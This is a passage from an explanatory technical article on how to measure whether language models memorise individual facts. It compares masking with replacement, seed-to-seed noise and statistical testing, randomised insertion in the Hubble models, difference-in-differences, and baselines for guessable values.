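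Their experiments suggest that this matters, at least for a whole field of knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web text, either masking the loss on medical tokens or replacing those tokens with a placeholder. With replacement, the largest model reached a loss on medical text that an unfiltered model could match with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When they deleted whole medical documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation to match the loss.

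Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical articles until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model trained with replacement needed about 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning. The model trained with masking needed about three times as many. Masking had therefore left the model with something that made medicine easier to learn, such as familiarity with medical words as input. These results come from masking a large share of the text on a subject, so they don't measure how much a model still learns about a single birthplace when only that birthplace is masked.

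Replacement can strengthen what the model learns about a withheld fact when the text gives the same information in other ways. If "Kecskemét" is masked from the loss but still visible to the model, the model can use it to predict "Hungary" in the next sentence. If a placeholder stands there instead, training is more likely to link Marrenbach herself with Hungary, which would make a Hungarian birthplace easier to guess. Similarly, if the annotation misses a later mention of the town, a model trained with masking can copy the name from the first sentence, but one trained with replacement has to predict it from what it knows about Marrenbach. This is the kind of training the researchers meant to withhold. Replacement may therefore not always be the stricter method, though nobody appears to have measured this effect for single facts.

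Loss at the masked positions also favours masking as a method, because masking acts directly on that loss and is partly responsible for its being high. Rathi and Radford call raw loss "privileged" in this respect, and also gave their largest models medical exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of questions, so the high loss did reflect missing knowledge. For a single fact, a useful check is to measure the loss gap again in a sentence that neither model trained on.

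### Mentions that the annotation misses

If the annotation marks the birthplace in Marrenbach's biography but misses a newspaper article about "Marrenbach's native Kecskemét", the comparison model learns the fact from the article. The loss gap then shrinks or disappears, although the exposed model has memorised the fact just as well as before.

How many facts a program finds depends heavily on how it defines and looks for them. The original LMLM annotation produced 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia. Feldman and colleagues rebuilt it with a better annotation model and got about 145 million, while their own method, which allows any short span of text to be a fact, produced about 240 million. Part of the increase arose because the original program cut every article off after 1,024 tokens, discarding about half of the text. But the two later counts come from the same articles, and the difference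 of almost 100 million shows how much the total depends on what counts as a fact. The model still learns in the usual way from any mention outside the definition.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labelling errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. When there were few errors to begin with, even a small increase made the filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it filtered more tokens, kept more medical knowledge out of the models but also made them worse at predicting other text. The same trade-off applies to single facts. Masking every occurrence of "Kecskemét" in the corpus would certainly cover Marrenbach's birthplace, but it would also withhold most of what the model learns about when to mention the town.

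The masking also has to start early enough. When Rathi and Radford trained normally for the first 40% of a run and only then began to mask, the filtering was about ten times less effective than when they masked throughout. Zhao and colleagues masked from the beginning of pre-training, but they acknowledge that some factual knowledge "remains unremoved", and their models kept some factual accuracy with the database switched off.

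### Lookup calls change the context

An LMLM and an ordinary model learn from differently formatted text, so it is hard to find a position where their losses can be compared fairly. Inside a lookup call, the subject and relation come right before the value, but an ordinary model has never trained on lookup calls. After the call, the LMLM can copy the answer. In plain text without a call, the LMLM gives the town's name less probability after "was born in" because it has learned that a marker usually comes next.

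The last problem can be large. If an LMLM gives the opening marker a probability of 0.95, all other tokens have to share the remaining 0.05. Even if the model has stored the birthplace, its loss on the town will be at least 3.0 nats. An ordinary model that has also stored it could have a loss near zero, and the gap of 3.0 nats would reflect formatting alone. A partial remedy is to forbid the marker and rescale the other probabilities to add to 1. Feldman and colleagues suppressed their markers this way when they tested models without the database.

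Zhao and colleagues note that likelihoods on plain and annotated text aren't directly comparable. The lookup calls also make the training text longer, so their largest LMLM took about 1.7 times as much computation to train as the standard model. All of these problems go away if both models train on the same text, with or without lookup calls, and only the mask differs. Plain text is simpler for measuring memorisation, because the lookup calls are there to make the finished model useful.

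### Masking one fact or all of them

An LMLM masks every fact that the annotation finds, so it also learns less about general patterns across those facts. A model trained on many birthplaces learns which towns are common birthplaces and that people with Hungarian names are often born in Hungary. If every birthplace is masked, the model misses much of this general knowledge.

In one published example, Rathi and Radford asked their models how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning. The unfiltered model answered contaminated food, while the model trained with masked medical tokens answered bullying, peer pressure and social media. If it had missed only one fact about botulism, it would probably still have named some kind of food or germ, so the masking seems to have had a broader effect.

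A third model makes it possible to separate general knowledge from knowledge of the fact. Suppose a colleague of Marrenbach's, Gergely Ostrovay, was born in Budapest, and treat the city's name as a single token. One model trains on everything, one trains with only Ostrovay's birthplace masked, and one trains with all facts masked. They give "Budapest" these probabilities (again made up):

| Training | Probability of "Budapest" | Loss (nats) |
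|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Only this fact masked | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| All facts masked | 0.0005 | 7.60 |

The gap between the first model and the last is 6.91 nats, a factor of 1,000 in probability. It splits exactly into two parts:

log(0.5 / 0.0005) = log(0.5 / 0.05) + log(0.05 / 0.0005)

6.91 = 2.30 + 4.61

The first part, 2.30 nats, comes from training on Ostrovay's birthplace itself, which made "Budapest" ten times as probable as it would otherwise have been. The other 4.61 nats come from training on all the other facts, which taught the model that Budapest is a common birthplace, especially for people with names like his. In this example, comparing with the fully masked model would overstate how much the model memorised the fact by a factor of three.

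The published TOFU curve compares a model trained on all the values with one trained on none of them, so it corresponds to the whole gap, not just the specific part. The general part may be smaller than it would be in a model trained from scratch, because Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had already learned from ordinary text which places and dates are common, and masking during fine-tuning doesn't remove that. The masked model still didn't learn whatever the TOFU profiles have in common. It may also have predicted poorly what kind of text follows the marker that introduces a returned value, since it never trained on any.

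The size of each part also depends on the order in which one adds the training signals. Suppose a fourth model trains with all facts masked except Ostrovay's birthplace, and gives "Budapest" a probability of 0.2. Going from the fully masked model to this one adds 5.99 nats, and unmasking all the other facts adds only 0.92. The total is still 6.91, but most of it now seems to come from the single fact, because the model also learns from the sentence about Ostrovay that Budapest is a possible birthplace, which it would otherwise have learned from other people's biographies. The first split is the right one for measuring what an ordinary model gained from one fact, because it withholds only that fact.

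Training a separate model for every fact would take far too much compute, but the random subsets that Feldman and Zhang used for images would also work for masks. One could divide the facts at random into 100 groups and train 100 models, masking every statement of the facts in a different group for each model. Each fact would then have one comparison model and 99 models exposed to it, and each model would still train on 99% of the facts, enough to learn which birthplaces are common. Ten groups would need only ten runs, but each model would miss a tenth of the facts. In both designs, each fact's comparison loss would come from a single training run.

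## Telling a real gap from training noise

A single training run is weak evidence of whether a model has memorised a fact, because repeating the run would give a different loss on that fact. Two models trained the same way on the same text can have losses of 6.2 and 7.0 nats on the same birthplace. A gap of 0.8 nats is evidence of memorisation only if gaps of that size are rare between models with the same exposure to the fact.

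### Why the same recipe gives different models

Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the text in a random order, both set by a number called the random seed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained 300-million-parameter models in groups of five and compared their average losses. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting values and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting values did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Estimates from five runs are rough, but either source alone seems to produce nearly as much variation as both together.

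This happens because small differences grow during training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes pairs of image classifiers trained identically from the same seed, except that one parameter in one of them was multiplied by 1.001 early on. After 128 epochs, the two disagreed on 5.14% of their predictions, compared with 5.19% for classifiers trained from different seeds. The change had much less effect in shorter runs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that this sensitivity is greatest at the start of training and then falls quickly.

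Masking a fact is also a small change that makes training runs diverge. Even with the same seed and data order, the masked run and the ordinary run are identical only up to the first masked token, and after that their losses on unrelated facts will differ too. If the sentence about Odile Marrenbach comes up in an early batch, the runs differ for most of training, so using the same seed helps most when the fact appears late.

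### Single facts vary more than averages

The loss on one birthplace may vary more between runs than the average loss, which has a standard deviation of 0.008 nats. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with new seeds at each of five sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

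In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed memorised passages from a model's training data, trained a new model, and counted how many of those passages it could still complete. The count was fairly stable across repeated runs, but the set of passages varied much more.

Predictions for the tokens that state facts are among those that vary most between training seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained with five different seeds. The models differed more on rare tokens and on content words, such as nouns, than on frequent tokens and function words. On rare tokens, the finished models were even less alike than the untrained ones. Larger models became more similar late in training, but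 the largest one tested had 410 million parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether the effect of one training example stands out from this noise. They trained small image classifiers with and without a given image, removing it by setting its weight in the loss to zero, and measured the change in loss on other images. They then calculated a p-value for each effect, which is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if removing the image had no effect. With 500 training images and varying starting values, the average p-value was 0.69, so most of the effects were indistinguishable from noise.

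Their test probably overstated the significance of the effects, because it treated all 2,500 pairings of 50 checkpoints as independent. But training on an example usually changes the loss on that example much more than the loss on others, so memorisation should be easier to detect.

### Building a null distribution

Judging whether a gap is real requires knowing how large gaps get when exposure makes no difference. The distribution of these gaps is called the null distribution, and there are two practical ways to estimate it.

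The method that needs less compute uses untreated facts, which neither model has trained on. In a masking experiment, one can mask some extra facts in both runs and record their gaps. If 128 of 1,000 untreated facts have a gap of at least 0.8 nats, the p-value for a gap of 0.8 is (128 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.13. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models' predictions agree closely on tokens they predict very well, so using facts that both models trained on would make the noise look too small. The untreated facts should resemble the tested ones in how rare their values are, how many tokens those values have and how hard they are to guess.

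The other way is to repeat the training with several seeds and measure how much the loss on this particular fact varies. This accounts for the loss being noisier on some facts than on others, but it requires many more training runs.

Untreated facts also show when one run is worse overall. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs in PolyPythias, with seeds 3 and 4, had sudden loss spikes and became outliers in accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) also found that their predictions differed much more from those of the other seeds. If such a run were the comparison model, many facts would have positive gaps for reasons unrelated to memorisation. The untreated facts would show much the same shift, so one can subtract their average gap from the treated facts' gaps.

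### A gap of 0.8 nats

Suppose the exposed model's loss on "Kecskemét" is 6.2 nats and the comparison model's is 7.0. The exposed model gives the town about 2.2 times the probability. Suppose also that each model's loss on the town has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats from seed to seed. The gap contains the noise of both runs, so if the runs are independent its standard deviation is

√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 nats

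The observed gap is 0.8 / 0.71 = 1.13 standard deviations above zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a gap this large or larger would occur by chance about 13% of the time. To keep the rate of false positives at 5%, the threshold would have to be 1.16 nats. (If 0.5 were already the standard deviation of the gap, the chance would be 5.5%, so a study should report which one it means.)

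Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise:

| Runs with the fact, and as many without | Standard deviation of average gap (nats) | Chance of an average gap of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.07% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.0003% |

These figures treat the standard deviation as known. If it had to be estimated from the same four runs of each kind, the 1.2% would rise to about 3%. Assuming a normal distribution may also be too optimistic, since a few runs can have very high losses on a fact.

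### Testing thousands of facts

A 5% threshold is too lenient for a large set of facts. If someone tests 10,000 facts and the model has memorised none of them, about 500 will still pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. With 10,000 facts and one pair of runs, the threshold rises to 4.42 standard deviations, or 3.1 nats. The 6.2-nat gap in the earlier Marrenbach example would pass easily, but a gap of 0.8 nats would need 16 runs of each kind to pass.

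There are rarely enough untreated facts to reach such a strict threshold without assuming a shape for the distribution. With 1,000 untreated facts, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, but the correction requires 0.000005. Reaching that would take about 200,000.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and chooses a threshold that controls the share of false positives among the facts that pass. In the example, noise alone would push about 23 of 10,000 facts above 2 nats, so if 500 facts exceed 2 nats, fewer than 5% of them are likely to be false positives. Noise would push about 1,290 facts above a threshold of 0.8 nats, so if 1,600 facts passed, most of them would probably be false positives. The procedure is suited to estimating how many facts a model has memorised, while the Bonferroni correction is better for a claim about one named person's birthplace.

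With either method, the gaps that pass tend to be overestimates, because a gap is more likely to pass when noise has enlarged it. Measuring the selected facts again in new runs removes this bias.

### Random insertion in the Hubble models

A natural corpus rarely supplies good untreated facts for comparison. If 256 web pages mention a person's birthplace, that person is probably famous, and the web will also contain many related facts about them. People whose birthplace appears on no page are probably much less famous, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of repetition with the effect of fame.

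Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *HUBBLE* by choosing at random how often each text would appear. Hubble is a set of open language models built for studying memorisation. Its eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two corpus lengths (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard models train on ordinary web text, while the perturbed models train on nearly the same text with book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions inserted.

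Wei and colleagues assigned most of the inserted texts at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They aimed for more than 1,000 examples at each of the two lowest levels, because small effects take the most data to detect. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the texts, and dropped short test questions that already appeared in the corpus. The copies made up only 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus, and the perturbed models did about as well as the standard ones on general tests.

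Because the assignment is random, the biographies with 16 copies don't differ systematically from those with none in how common their birthplaces are or how easy they are to guess. Any particular pair of biographies may differ, but the differences average out over a large group. The texts with zero copies are therefore fair controls, and they can also correct the loss gap:

effect of 16 copies = average gap for texts with 16 copies − average gap for texts with 0 copies

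Suppose the standard model's loss on birthplaces averages 7.0 nats, both for biographies with zero copies and for those with 16. The perturbed model's loss averages 5.5 nats on the first group and 1.0 on the second. The gaps between the models are then 1.5 and 6.0 nats, and subtracting the first from the second leaves 4.5 nats due to the 16 copies. The other 1.5 nats come from what the perturbed model learned from the rest of the biographies, such as their fixed format, and from any overall difference between the two runs. This subtraction matters because Hubble has only one run for each combination. About 17 insertions fell in each batch of the shorter runs, so the standard and perturbed models would have started to diverge almost immediately.

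Wei and colleagues tested whether loss alone could separate inserted biographies from those with zero copies, using the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The figures below show how much the signal depends on repetition. Each is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted biography has a lower loss than a randomly chosen zero-copy one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Copies in training | Probability |
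|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 |

A single copy of a biography was barely detectable this way. But the test compares different biographies within one model, and some biographies are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Comparing the same biography in two models removes this source of noise and could detect weaker memorisation.

The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly all tasks than those trained on 100 billion, when the training data contained the same number of copies of a text. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. The longer run also has more training between copies, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of relative frequency from that of spacing. At both corpus lengths, the larger models needed fewer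 copies to memorise a text.

Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared in training. Wei and colleagues trained six additional models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the texts during only part of the training. The finished model had not memorised the texts if all the copies came in the first quarter, but if they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that received them throughout.

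### Difference-in-differences within one run

Two years ago, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, showed how to estimate memorisation without training a second model. They used saved checkpoints from a single run and a method from economics called difference-in-differences. It compares how much the loss falls on texts the model trains on with how much it falls on held-out texts over the same period. In terms of loss, the estimate is

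effect = (loss before − loss after, trained texts) − (loss before − loss after, held-out texts)

"Before" is a checkpoint just before the model trains on the texts, and "after" is any later checkpoint. Each loss is an average over a group. Suppose the loss falls from 6.0 to 4.0 nats on birthplaces in the training texts, and from 6.3 to 5.6 nats on held-out birthplaces. The estimated effect is the difference between the two drops, 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3 nats. Subtracting only the final losses would give 1.6 nats, because it would include the 0.3 nats by which the groups already differed.

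The estimate relies on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that without training on these texts, the model's loss on them would have fallen by the same amount as its loss on the held-out texts. The second, no anticipation, is that training on a text has no effect before the training happens.

Both assumptions are plausible for whole texts drawn at random, but less so for facts. If later documents repeat the birthplaces in the trained group but not those in the held-out group, the two groups' loss trends aren't parallel. If an earlier document already stated a birthplace, the "before" loss is lower than it would be for a new fact, so the estimate measures only what the later text added.

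Difference-in-differences can also be less noisy than subtracting the final losses, because it measures each text against its own earlier loss. Lesci and colleagues show that it is less noisy when the correlation between the earlier and later losses is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of its estimate is less than half that from subtracting the final losses.

They applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. They adjusted their confidence intervals to account for testing many groups and checkpoints at once. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, while the smallest model retained nothing measurable. Training on a text had a larger immediate effect when the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, was higher. By the end of the first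 epoch, many groups had no detectable effect left, and the effect was largest for the texts used most recently in training. Hubble's timing experiments, which inserted texts at random, later supported this finding about recent texts.

### Costs, and what each design describes

| Design | New training runs | What the result describes | Unit of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with and without the fact | Two per repeat | The training recipe | One fact |
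| One matched pair | Two | Two particular models | One fact, if the gap is well above the noise |
| Random insertion, as in Hubble | One, or two with a standard model | One trained model | Average for each number of copies |
| Difference-in-differences | None, if checkpoints exist | One trained model | Average for each group of texts |

Training an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU-hours. Confirming one gap of 0.8 nats among 10,000 facts needs 16 runs of each kind, which would take about 244,000 GPU-hours at that size. That is more than the roughly 200,000 Wei and colleagues used for the whole project. Training each model on a random subset of the data, as in the work on counterfactual memorisation, spreads this compute over many facts.

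One can also test many changes in the same run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) states that this is valid only when the effect of each change does not depend on which others are present. Wei and colleagues checked for such interference by training three smaller models, each with only one of their three categories of inserted text. The results closely matched those of the model trained on all three.

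The average gap over repeated runs can differ from the gap in any one model. If the average for a fact is 3 nats, every run may have a gap of about 3, or half the runs may have stored the fact with a gap of 6 and the rest not at all. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how training data changes the whole distribution of results, since that distribution can change a lot while its average stays the same. A privacy complaint about a released model depends on whether that model stored the fact, which an average over other runs can't establish.

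*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates how removing training data would change a single model. The method fixes every random choice in training, so that only the data can change the result, and calculates how small changes in each example's weight would alter the finished model. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the fine-tuning data of a 2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. The method requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not.

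Fixing the random choices makes a gap repeatable, but the gap still includes side effects of changing the training data. Masking Marrenbach's birthplace may shift the model's loss on Gergely Ostrovay's birthplace by 0.5 nats, and the same shift will appear every time someone repeats the pair of runs. A gap of 0.8 nats on Marrenbach's own birthplace would then be weak evidence that the model had memorised it.

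## Frequent facts and guessable answers

A loss gap well above the noise still depends on both how often the training text states the fact and how common the value is across all subjects. Many texts say that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, but few other well-known people were born there. An obscure accountant's birthplace may appear on only one page, but if it is London, a model has a fair chance of guessing it.

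The table gives made-up figures for the birthplaces of four people. The comparison model trained on none of the statements of the fact.

| Statements in the text | Birthplace | Comparison model: probability | Exposed model: probability | Exposed model: loss (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2.81 | 0.69 |
| 1 | Kecskemét | 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | London | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.46 |
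| 1,000 | Kecskemét | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 6.86 |

With one statement, the exposed model's loss is much lower for London only because London is easier to guess. The statement doubled the probability of both towns, so the gap in loss between the training runs is the same for each. With 1,000 statements, the exposed model predicts both towns equally well, but the gap is twice as large for Kecskemét because the model had more to learn.

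A gap can't exceed the comparison model's loss, because the exposed model's loss can't fall below zero. For London the limit is 3.51 nats, so a gap of 3.46 means the model has learned nearly everything it could. The form of the counterfactual score that divides the gap by the comparison loss shows this, and is about 0.99 for both towns in the last two rows. For common values, this score is worth reporting next to the raw gap.

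### The no-knowledge baseline

The no-knowledge baseline is the average loss of a predictor that gives every value its true share and ignores who the subject is. It equals the entropy of the value distribution:

no-knowledge baseline = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of subjects that have the value v. If there are k equally common values, the entropy is log k.

Zucchet and colleagues could calculate this exactly for their invented biographies. They drew birthplaces from 800 cities, universities from 200, majors from 100 and employers from 500. The baseline is therefore 6.7 nats for a birthplace and 4.6 for a major. The average over all six attributes, including the date of birth, is about 6.8 nats.

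Researchers trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 people, and tested it on each person with sentence templates it had not seen used for that person. Its loss fell quickly to the baseline, stayed there for a while, and then fell further. During the plateau, the model had learned which values were possible but almost never picked the right one. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. An average loss below the baseline requires some information about individuals, so in this setting the researchers could detect knowledge without training a second model.

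The right baseline for a single fact is −log p(v), where p(v) is the share of facts of that kind with the same value v. The entropy is the wrong baseline unless all values are equally common. Suppose 10% of people were born in the capital and the rest were spread evenly over 900 towns. The entropy is 6.4 nats, but a predictor that knows only these shares has a loss of 2.3 nats on someone born in the capital and 6.9 on anyone else.

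In ordinary text, nobody knows these shares exactly, and a person's name or profession may make some values more likely. One can estimate the baseline by hiding the subject from the model. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) describes such a test on masked language models, which fill in blanked-out words. In "was born in" sentences, for example, the researchers compared the places the models predicted with and without the person's name. The correlation between the two sets of predictions was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations tested. The researchers concluded that the models were mostly doing "guided guessing", with only moderate influence from the subject.

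A comparison model can also do worse than the baseline. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Soon after the plateau, its loss on them rose above the baseline because it had begun giving confident wrong answers. Such overconfidence can inflate the gap between a comparison model and an exposed model. If the comparison model gives the right city a probability of 0.0001, its loss is 9.2 nats, which is 2.5 more than the baseline for 800 cities. An exposed model with a loss of 0.2 would then have a gap of 9.0 nats, of which 2.5 come from the comparison model's overconfidence. Contextual memorisation, which uses the comparison model's lowest loss at any epoch, would remove some of this excess. The effect may differ when only one fact is masked, because the comparison model has still trained on the rest of the person's biography.

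### Withholding one statement or all of them

Suppose 100 documents state a famous engineer's birthplace, and a model trained on all of them gives the right town a probability of 0.95. The probability is 0.94 if the model is trained without one of the documents and 0.02 if it is trained without any of them.

| Withheld | Comparison model's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 0.94 | log(0.95 / 0.94) = 0.01 nats |
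| All 100 documents | 0.02 | log(0.95 / 0.02) = 3.86 nats |

The smaller gap measures only what one document adds when the other 99 stay in the training data, so 100 such gaps don't add up to the larger one. If every document had a gap of 0.01 nats, the sum would be only about 1 nat.

Zhang and colleagues define counterfactual memorisation in terms of withholding one document at a time. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how much memorisation this definition can miss. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Most records were unique, but 100 questions had five versions each: the original answer and four copies with one token swapped for a random one.

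Training on a record lowered its loss by an average of 1.41 if the record was unique, but only 0.50 if it had near-duplicates, because most models trained without a given version had still trained on some of the others. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely. Those answers averaged 0.36 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the unique ones. A small difference in loss from training on one document is therefore weak evidence that a model can't produce the text.

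In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) reported an early experiment that withheld all the relevant documents. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, an open model, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. Rare facts didn't seem to be harder in themselves, since people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

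To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 web corpus. They then took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, which the first model already answered badly.

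This is good evidence that models learn frequent facts from the documents that mention them, but weaker evidence about rare facts, since loss can fall a lot without changing accuracy. The deletions also removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training affects those questions too. Comparing them with questions whose documents stayed in the corpus would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from the shorter training.

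### Counting the statements of a fact

Withholding every statement of a fact requires finding them all, but the appearance of two names together is only a rough sign that a document states the fact. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

Searching for names as strings also introduces errors. "Buffalo" can mean a city in New York, its football team or an animal, and an article about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled mentions in English Wikipedia with the entities they refer to. They combined the links added by Wikipedia's editors with two programs, one that uses context to identify which entity a name refers to and one that connects pronouns and descriptions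 to names. They then retrieved passages for 1,000 entities and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each passage mentioned the right entity.

Searching by these labels stayed at least 97% accurate as more passages were retrieved per entity. Accuracy fell to 84% when searching for the exact name, and to 27% when searching for all known aliases and ignoring capitalisation. If the alias search were used to choose what to delete from a comparison corpus, most of the deleted text would be about something else. Searching only for the exact name would leave in passages that use only a nickname or "he".

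Gottesman and colleagues also trained 12 models on the labelled corpus. For one with a billion parameters, the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mentioned the subject, the number that mentioned the answer, or the page views of their Wikipedia articles. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either name no longer correlated with accuracy. So a common answer doesn't seem to be enough for a model to get such questions right.

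Even an accurate count of a fact's appearances doesn't show whether a model knows it at a given checkpoint. Between checkpoints, the billion-parameter model both learned and forgot a larger share of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of the facts in the most frequent group (more than 1,000 passages) and learned 8% of those in the rarest group (at most 10). The loss gap on a fact can therefore depend on which checkpoint one tests.

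### When frequent strings are memorised later

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* shows how the choice of measure can reverse the effect of frequency. The researchers picked three strings of different frequency from an artificial language. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on data that included every copy of a string and, for comparison, on the same data without any copies of it.

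Under the recollection measure, which uses a fixed loss threshold of 0.2, the most frequent string counted as memorised at epoch 6, the next at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed this order.

A frequent string in this language follows grammar rules that many other strings also use. A model can learn those rules without training on the string itself, so the comparison model's loss on it is low. If that loss is 0.3 for a frequent string and 1.0 for a rare one, the exposed model's loss has to fall below 0.3 for the frequent string to count as memorised, but only below 1.0 for the rare one.

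The reversal doesn't always occur. In another artificial language, the researchers compared the most frequent 10% of strings with the least frequent 10% and found that the counterfactual and contextual scores were nearly equal.

For facts, the effect could easily go the other way. In the artificial language, the same rules make a string both frequent and easy to predict, but a person's fame doesn't make their birthplace easier to guess. Napoleon's birthplace appears in many texts, but a model trained on none of them would be unlikely to guess Ajaccio. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining is consistent with this, since deleting the relevant documents hurt accuracy most on frequent facts. The effect seen in the artificial language is more likely for relations where frequent facts also have common values. For example, if most people whose native language is often mentioned in a corpus are native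 English speakers, a comparison model could guess many of those facts.

### Prior-aware memorisation

Retraining a large model to find out whether it could have guessed a few words is very expensive. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the finished model. They split a training sequence into a prefix p and a suffix s, and count it as memorised if it meets two conditions:

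P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The condition on m requires the model to give the suffix a reasonable probability after its real prefix. The condition on n requires that probability to be much higher than the suffix's probability in general. In their example, a model may continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" just because that name is a common placeholder.

P(s) is the average probability of the suffix over all prefixes in the training data, which is too many to compute. Tiwari and colleagues estimate it from a random sample of prefixes q₁ to q_c:

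P(s) ≈ (1/c) Σ P(s | qᵢ)

They used 5,000 prefixes and repeated the estimate five times. With that many prefixes, their error bound limits the estimate's standard deviation to 0.007. That is precise enough for a common phrase, but it guarantees little for a name with a probability of one in a million.

To compare the ratio with retraining, they trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and chose 50 sequences that ended in a name. For each sequence, they trained a comparison model on text that excluded it. The correlation between the logarithm of the ratio and the counterfactual score was 0.71.

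This is less impressive than it sounds, because both scores contain the same term:

counterfactual score = log P(s | p), exposed model − log P(s | p), comparison model

prior-aware score = log P(s | p), exposed model − log P(s), exposed model

The two scores would have a correlation of 0.5 even if the three quantities in these formulas were unrelated and had equal variance. The comparison models' training data also lacked only the exact sequence, so the models could still learn the name from other sentences. The experiment therefore tested the ratio against the effect of one statement of a fact, not of every statement of it.

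Tiwari and colleagues applied their test to the open models OPT and Llama. In the largest versions, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under earlier measures failed the test. The share was highest when the suffix was a four-token name, often of a well-known person or place. About 40% of the sequences that occur only once in the training data still failed, so the number of exact copies is a poor guide to whether a model could have predicted the text anyway.

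The percentages depend on the thresholds. The earlier measures counted a four-token name as memorised if the model gave it a probability of at least 1%, so they included many names that the model predicts only weakly. The researchers set n separately for each model, using the average ratio on easily predicted phrases, and note that this doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of false positives. They describe the ratio as a way of ranking sequences rather than a calibrated replacement for the counterfactual score. They tested only base models, because further training for chat changes the text that the random prefixes should represent.

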